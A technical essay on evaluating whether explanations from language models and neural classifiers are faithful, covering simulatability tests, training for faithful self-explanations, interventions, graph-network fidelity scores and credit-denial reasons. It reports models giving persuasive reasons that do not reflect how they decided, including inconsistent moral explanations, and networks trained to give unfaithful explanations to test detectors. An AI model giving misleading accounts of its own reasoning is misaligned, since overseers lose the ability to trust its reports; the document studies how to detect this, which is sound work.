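To compare language models, RORA gave each model the dataset's answer and had it write a justification. One question was whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, two American baseball teams. GPT-3.5 replied that it could not justify the given answer, "true", because it was inaccurate. RORA would score that reply by how well it supports "true", although the model evidently disagreed. Scores based on the correct label measure how good an argument is, and a model can write a good argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

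Scoring reasons against the model's own answer comes closer to testing faithfulness, but a persuasive reason invented to fit the answer would also score well. Chen, Brahman and colleagues applied REV to chain-of-thought reasoning from GPT-3 and LaMDA on commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, yet their reasons had average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99. Each model's reasons supported its wrong answers about as well as its right ones.

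### Predicting the model on related inputs

An invented reason is less likely to help predict the model's answer to a different question. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this test on 18 models from 2025 in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. It also answered a related question about another real case from the same dataset, one that differed from the first in at most two features.

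Five other language models then predicted the answer to the related question. They always received the original question and answer, and made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. A restatement of the answer therefore adds nothing, so this test needs no correction like REV's or RORA's. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

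NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Explanations made predictions more accurate for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. The type of question mattered more than size. Average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations made predictions worse.

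In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the model's answer to a related question wrong. About 15% of explanations from the smallest Qwen model were highly misleading, as were 6% to 9% of those from the leading proprietary models.

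Some prediction errors were unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for one Qwen model and 91.0% for one Gemma model. The measured values were about 35%, so this randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

A better prediction doesn't prove that the explanation came from knowledge of the model's own workings. Any competent explanation of heart disease would mention age, and that alone could help a predictor. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

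| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage is small, since explanations from a model with no access to the one it was explaining provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth could also arise if a model's explanation reveals its general beliefs about heart disease but not what decided this case. For NSG, the difference between the two columns is stronger evidence of faithfulness than the first column alone.

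If the predictors reported probabilities instead of a single choice, the same experiment would measure, in bits, how much the explanations help predict the model's own next answer. Mayne and colleagues' main results cover only two-way choices on tabular data, in settings where the models had no obvious incentive to mislead. They mention a concurrent 2026 study by Hong and Roth, which used related questions written by a language model and also found that explanations help.

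### Training for faithful explanations

Nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful for a given model, so there is nothing obvious to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built a substitute from the model's behaviour. They hid each word of an input in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

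influence of w = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without w)

The most influential word then became the basis for three styles of explanation. In the attribution style, the model names the word. In the redaction style, it repeats the text with the word blanked out. In the counterfactual style, it replaces the word with one that should change the answer, for example "hate" with "love".

They trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such explanations at a time. To test an explanation, they edited the input as the explanation indicated and gave it to the model in a new session. The explanation counted as faithful if the model's answer changed. The larger model's results before and after training were:

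| Style | Sentiment of posts | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

The smaller model improved in eight of nine settings. Training on correct answers instead of explanations mostly made little difference or lowered the scores, so the gains didn't come simply from more practice at the task.

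The percentages are low partly because hiding one word often can't change the answer. Sentiment has only two classes, so if hiding some single word flips the answer, hiding the most influential word does too. Hiding that word flipped the larger model's answer in only 30.4% of a sample of training examples. If the test examples were similar and training did not make the answers easier to flip, the trained model's 25.5% for attribution is close to the most that a one-word explanation could achieve.

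Some of the improvement carried over to explanations the models had not been trained on. Models trained on attribution, which means naming the important word, also became better at redacting or replacing words. This transfer between styles was the most consistent finding. Transfer between tasks was weaker. Training on attribution for sentiment raised the larger model's attribution score by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news, but redaction and replacement transferred poorly. When the models could use several words, only attribution improved consistently at each explanation length.

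The training examples and the test use nearly the same criterion, so some improvement was to be expected. Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had merely learned a fixed trick, and found that the named words changed with the task, from "hate" and "can't" for sentiment to "Iraq" and "Google" for news. This rules out a single memorised list, but an outsider would also pick those words. A useful further test would be to compare the explanations with another model's, as Mayne and colleagues did.

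The training may also have made the model's answers easier to change. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but their figures show that attribution training lowered the larger model's accuracy on news topics from 81.5% to 59.7%. A less reliable classifier may change its answer after almost any edit, which would raise the faithfulness score without improving the explanations. This can't explain all the gains, because accuracy on sentiment rose. Comparing how often hiding a random word changes the answer before and after training would show how much of the improvement comes from the explanations.

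## Confirming a score by intervention and choosing a criterion

Editing a text and running the model again, as Doi and colleagues did, is an intervention. Interventions can show whether the model uses one output to compute another or whether both respond to the same cause, which the mutual information between the two outputs cannot show.

### Observed and interventional information

In both networks that produced the same table of 200 nodules, the spiculation and malignancy outputs agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits. Setting the spiculation output by coin toss, regardless of the scan, distinguishes the two networks. In the network with separate branches, half of the malignancy outputs are positive under either setting, so the setting and the malignancy output share no information. In the network that uses the spiculation output to predict malignancy, the malignancy output still matches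 the setting 82% of the time, and the two share 0.32 bits.

Causal notation writes P(b|do(a)) for the probability of b when someone sets A to a, and P(b|a) for its probability among cases where A happened to equal a. Information flow, which Ay and Polani defined in 2008, is mutual information with the first in place of the second:

I(A→B) = Σₐ P(a) Σ_b P(b|do(a)) log₂ [P(b|do(a)) / Σₐ′ P(a′)P(b|do(a′))]

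The flow can also exceed the observed information. Suppose a network classifies a nodule as malignant if it has spikes and no calcium, and half the nodules in the data have both while the rest have neither. Every diagnosis is benign, so the spikes and the diagnosis share no information. Deciding by coin toss whether each nodule has spikes gives a flow of 0.31 bits, but only because it creates nodules with spikes and no calcium, which never occur in the data.

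Averaging over scans can hide an effect. If the diagnosis is the XOR of two independent units, overwriting one with the result of a coin toss changes the diagnosis in half the scans. The flow is still zero because the changes are equally common in both directions. A builder should therefore compare each scan's output before and after the edit.

### When conditioning can replace intervention

Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *GLANCE*, propose normalised mutual information as a measure of faithfulness. Their system explains an image classifier by training a second network to recreate images from the classifier's latent features, then scoring how much each feature matters. If E is the latent features and X the explanations, their index is

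I(E;X) / √(H(E)H(X))

Their proof starts from information flow and replaces P(x|do(e)) with P(x|e), on the grounds that the integrals cover the entire space. Covering the entire space isn't enough to justify the replacement. In the nodule example, the sums also cover every value of both outputs, yet the network with separate branches has an observed mutual information of 0.32 bits and an information flow of zero.

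The replacement is valid if B doesn't affect A and no other variable affects both, unless it affects B only through A. Random assignment of A guarantees these conditions. They also hold if an explanation depends on the image only through the latent features. The proof relies on this assumption in using P(x|e) as the explanation's probability. If it is true, the result is correct for GLANCE's own explanations, but not for the stated reason.

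The assumption is doubtful for LIME and the three other methods that Kori and colleagues compare with GLANCE. These methods work from the image itself, so the image affects both the latent features and the explanation. GLANCE scored 0.97 on the index and the others scored between 0.22 and 0.92, but these figures may not all measure flow.

Even a valid index would measure only the information that flows from the latent features to the explanation, so an explanation that reported a feature the classifier ignores could score highly. The index also favours long explanations. If the latent features carry 20 bits, an explanation that copies all of them scores 1, while one that reports only the 5 bits the classifier uses scores 5/√(20 × 5) = 0.5.

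For Elton's R, the builder can replace intervention with conditioning only by measuring the whole shared layer, because the scan reaches both branches only through that layer. But this measurement is uninformative in a network without randomness. The scan is a common cause of the individual units, so the builder has to edit those units instead of just measuring them.

### Editing weights, internal values and inputs

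Zeroing a generated weight is the easiest edit but the least informative, because it only removes the displayed contribution when a SENN adds up its terms. Both sets of weights in the earlier calcification example would pass this test, although calcium counts as evidence for cancer under only one of them. The builder has to change the input to tell them apart.

Overwriting a concept score or latent unit tests what the later layers do with it. A replacement value taken from another scan is one the unit can produce, while zero may not be. Overwriting a single unit can also have no effect even when the later layers use it. For example, if the diagnosis is positive when either of two duplicate units is on, switching off only one changes nothing. The builder should therefore overwrite units in groups as well as singly.

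Other tests delete or keep parts of the input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three criteria from earlier work. Let s(x) be the model's score for the class it predicted, R the selected features and φ a list of feature weights:

- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). A large drop is good, because it means the prediction depends on the selection.
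- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone). A small drop is good, because it means the selection supports the prediction by itself.
- Infidelity = E[(φ·u − [s(x) − s(x − u)])²], where u is a random change to the input. A low value is good, because it means the weights predict how the score responds.

If deleting the selection R produces the same input as keeping only the features outside R, the comprehensiveness of R equals the sufficiency score of those features. The two criteria for R are therefore computed from different inputs, and a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other.

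### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting most of an input can change a prediction simply because what remains looks unlike anything the model was trained on. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2023) studies this problem in networks that classify graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds, and an explanation is a small part of the graph, called a subgraph.

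They begin with an information-theoretic definition. A classifier with output Ŷ is explainable if some method of selecting subgraphs satisfies two conditions:

- I(Ŷ; G | G contains the selected subgraph) ≤ ζ, on average over the selected subgraphs. Among graphs that contain the subgraph, the other details reveal almost nothing more about the output.
- The selected subgraphs have at most s edges on average.

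There are too many possible graphs to estimate this mutual information, so researchers need a computable substitute that ranks explanations in the same order as the mutual information would. The usual substitutes, Fid+ and Fid−, are the graph versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In one collection of molecules, the part that makes a molecule likely to cause mutations is a nitro group with only two edges. A classifier trained on whole molecules may give a meaningless prediction for a nitro group alone.

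Zheng and colleagues therefore make smaller changes. In their tests, the new Fid+ deletes each selected edge with probability 0.1, the new Fid− does the same to each unselected one, and both average over 50 samples. To check the scores, they took the subgraphs known to determine the labels, corrupted them by varying amounts, and correlated each score with the amount of corruption. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fid+ and +1 for Fid−. For one network on the molecules, the original Fid+ and Fid− had correlations of −0.19 and −0.28, while the new versions had −1.00 and 1.00.

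The new scores were nearly perfect in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset. In the eighth, both the old and new scores ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the reference order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this network generalised poorly. But the reference is based on the known subgraphs, which describe how the labels were made. If the network had learned something else, the reference could be wrong rather than the fidelity scores.

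Small changes also make a weaker test because they often leave the explanation intact. With a two-edge explanation and independent deletions, both edges survive in 81% of samples. To avoid unnatural inputs, EVAL-X instead trains a separate network on partly hidden inputs, and observer prediction tests can use real cases.

### Graph explanations with zero faithfulness

Self-explaining graph networks select a subgraph and predict from it alone. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions the usual training objectives lead to "trivial explanations", the smallest subgraphs for which the classifier gives the same label as for the whole graph.

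Such an explanation can score zero for faithfulness. Suppose the task is to decide whether a graph has any edges, and the explanation for a graph with three edges is one of them. That edge is sufficient, because the answer stays "yes" whatever happens to the others. It isn't necessary, because deleting it leaves two more. The faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of

sufficiency = exp(−p) and necessity = 1 − exp(−q)

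where p is the share of changes outside the explanation that alter the prediction, and q is the share of changes inside it that do. (This sufficiency, unlike the earlier one, is better when higher.) Here q is zero, so necessity and faithfulness are zero too. The paper says that necessity is 1 when every change alters the prediction, but by this formula it is only 0.63, so even a perfect explanation scores 0.77.

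The explanation is true despite its score of zero, since one edge is enough. To score above zero, it would have to list every edge. A more serious problem is that a different classifier, which checks that no node is isolated, has the same trivial explanations whenever the two classifiers agree, so a reader couldn't tell from them which rule the model follows.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that explanations can fail more completely. In one of its datasets, the label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pick the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. This is the same kind of code that L2X learned with pixels. One network trained without manipulation was 98.9% accurate and selected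 green and violet nodes.

Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks to give explanations known to be unfaithful, then checked which tests would reject them. On the molecules, Fid+ rejected only 4% to 5% of these explanations. Their own test, EST, which checks whether any graph between the selection and the full input changes the prediction, rejected 94% to 97%. On the coloured graphs, EST rejected only about half. Zheng and colleagues' mutual-information definition would in principle reject the green and violet nodes, because every graph contains them and their presence therefore doesn't reduce uncertainty about the output.

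EST is designed to err towards rejection, so it may reject a faithful explanation because an intermediate graph looks unnatural. It also can't detect unnecessary material in an explanation. When one network presented the entire input as its explanation, EST rejected none of them.

### Why criteria disagree

Even small changes to a test can change which model looks more faithful. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) reports sufficiency scores for two networks. When the test could delete edges or swap in parts of other graphs, the first network scored 81 and the second 78. When the test could only delete edges, the first scored 82 and the second 84.

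A test can even introduce its own common cause. Suppose an explanation has two edges, only one of which matters, and the test deletes a number of them equal to 10% of the edges in the whole graph. In a graph with 10 edges, it deletes one of the two, which is the important edge half the time, while in a graph with 20 edges it always deletes both. The explanation's necessity score then depends on the size of the whole graph.

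Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20 for the full input. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, and the other two criteria use the two features with the highest weights:

| Weights on features 1–4 | Selected features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
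|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion favours a different explanation because the features interact. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by 2 and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proves that one explanation can be optimal on ten faithfulness criteria at once, which appears to be the opposite conclusion. But the proof assumes that there is a set of weights whose sums track the effects of removing features as well as possible for every collection of removals. It implies that removing a set of features with a larger total weight never has a smaller effect.

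No weights can satisfy that condition in the four-feature example. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the weights must decrease in the same order, and features 1 and 2 together must outweigh features 3 and 4. But removing features 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 14, while removing features 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19. The theorem can apply when the effects of removing features add up, but builders can't assume they do in a neural network.

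Shanklin and colleagues describe each criterion by three choices: which inputs it compares with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. Infidelity, for example, compares randomly changed inputs with the original, treats a small squared gap between predicted and actual changes in the score as better, and averages the results. They reconstruct eight criteria this way.

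They conclude that the criteria test different claims, and that an explanation doesn't specify which claim is meant. A list of words could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that the words are enough to produce it. This account of the disagreement is convincing, and it means that a builder has to state the claim before choosing a test. The account covers only changes to inputs, but a builder who edits latent units faces the same three choices.

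### The reasons for denying credit

US lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses the Shapley method to divide the difference in score among the factors, averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors' values could be replaced. It then reports the factors that contribute most.

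The notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and one of its purposes is to help people qualify. Both favour a reference just inside the approval boundary. The regulation's example similarly uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each variable.

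Knowing the setting is not enough to decide how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

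Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also miss factors that matter. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither is ranked as contributing to it. A lender could also report the effects of correcting pairs of factors, though a short notice has little room for them.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A nodule model has a shared layer of 64 units and two branches, one with a yes-or-no output for spiculation and the other with a yes-or-no output for cancer. A builder runs the model on 1,000 held-out scans, and each output is positive for about half of them. The builder wants to test the claim that the model uses the feature behind its spiculation output to diagnose cancer.

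Before measuring anything, the builder decides to replace a unit's value with its value from a randomly chosen scan, to count a change in the malignancy output as support for the claim, and to report the number of scans in which the output changes.

For the information score, the builder splits each unit at its median and calculates R:

| | Bits shared with malignancy | Bits shared with spiculation | Product | Malignancy outputs changed by edit | Spiculation outputs changed by edit |
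|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 12 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 492 | 5 |
| Unit 40 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 4 | 489 |
| Other 62 units | – | – | 0.02 in total | at most 6 each | at most 6 each |

R is 0.96. In 1,000 shuffles that keep each scan's two outputs paired, R averages less than 0.0001, so chance can't explain the score.

The edits contradict the claim. Overwriting unit 40 changes the spiculation output in 489 scans, which shows that the edit works, but it changes the malignancy output in only 4, no more than edits to unrelated units do.

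The diagnosis might still rely on a backup copy of unit 40's information in other units. To check, the builder replaces every unit except unit 12 at once with values from another scan. The malignancy output changes in only 11 scans, so the diagnosis doesn't rely much on any backup. Combinations like the edited ones also occur naturally, since units 12 and 40 fall on opposite sides of their medians in 100 of the original scans. In 98 of those, the malignancy output follows unit 12.

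Unit 12 might respond to spikes, so the builder also tests the effect of removing the spikes from the image. A radiologist digitally smooths the edges of 50 nodules for which both outputs were positive, without changing their size. The spiculation output becomes negative for 46 of them, but the malignancy output changes for only one.

R correctly indicates that the two outputs are related, but the edits show that the model doesn't use spiculation to diagnose cancer. The edits are the relevant test here because the claim is that the model uses it. The display should present spiculation as a separate finding, not as a reason for the diagnosis.

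R can also be near zero when edits to the unit change both outputs. The branches may be using a combination such as XOR, which R misses. To check, the builder can repeat the edits using only replacement values from real scans of similar nodules. If both outputs still change, the builder can conclude that both use the unit. If they change only when the unit is set to an extreme value, that claim remains unproven.
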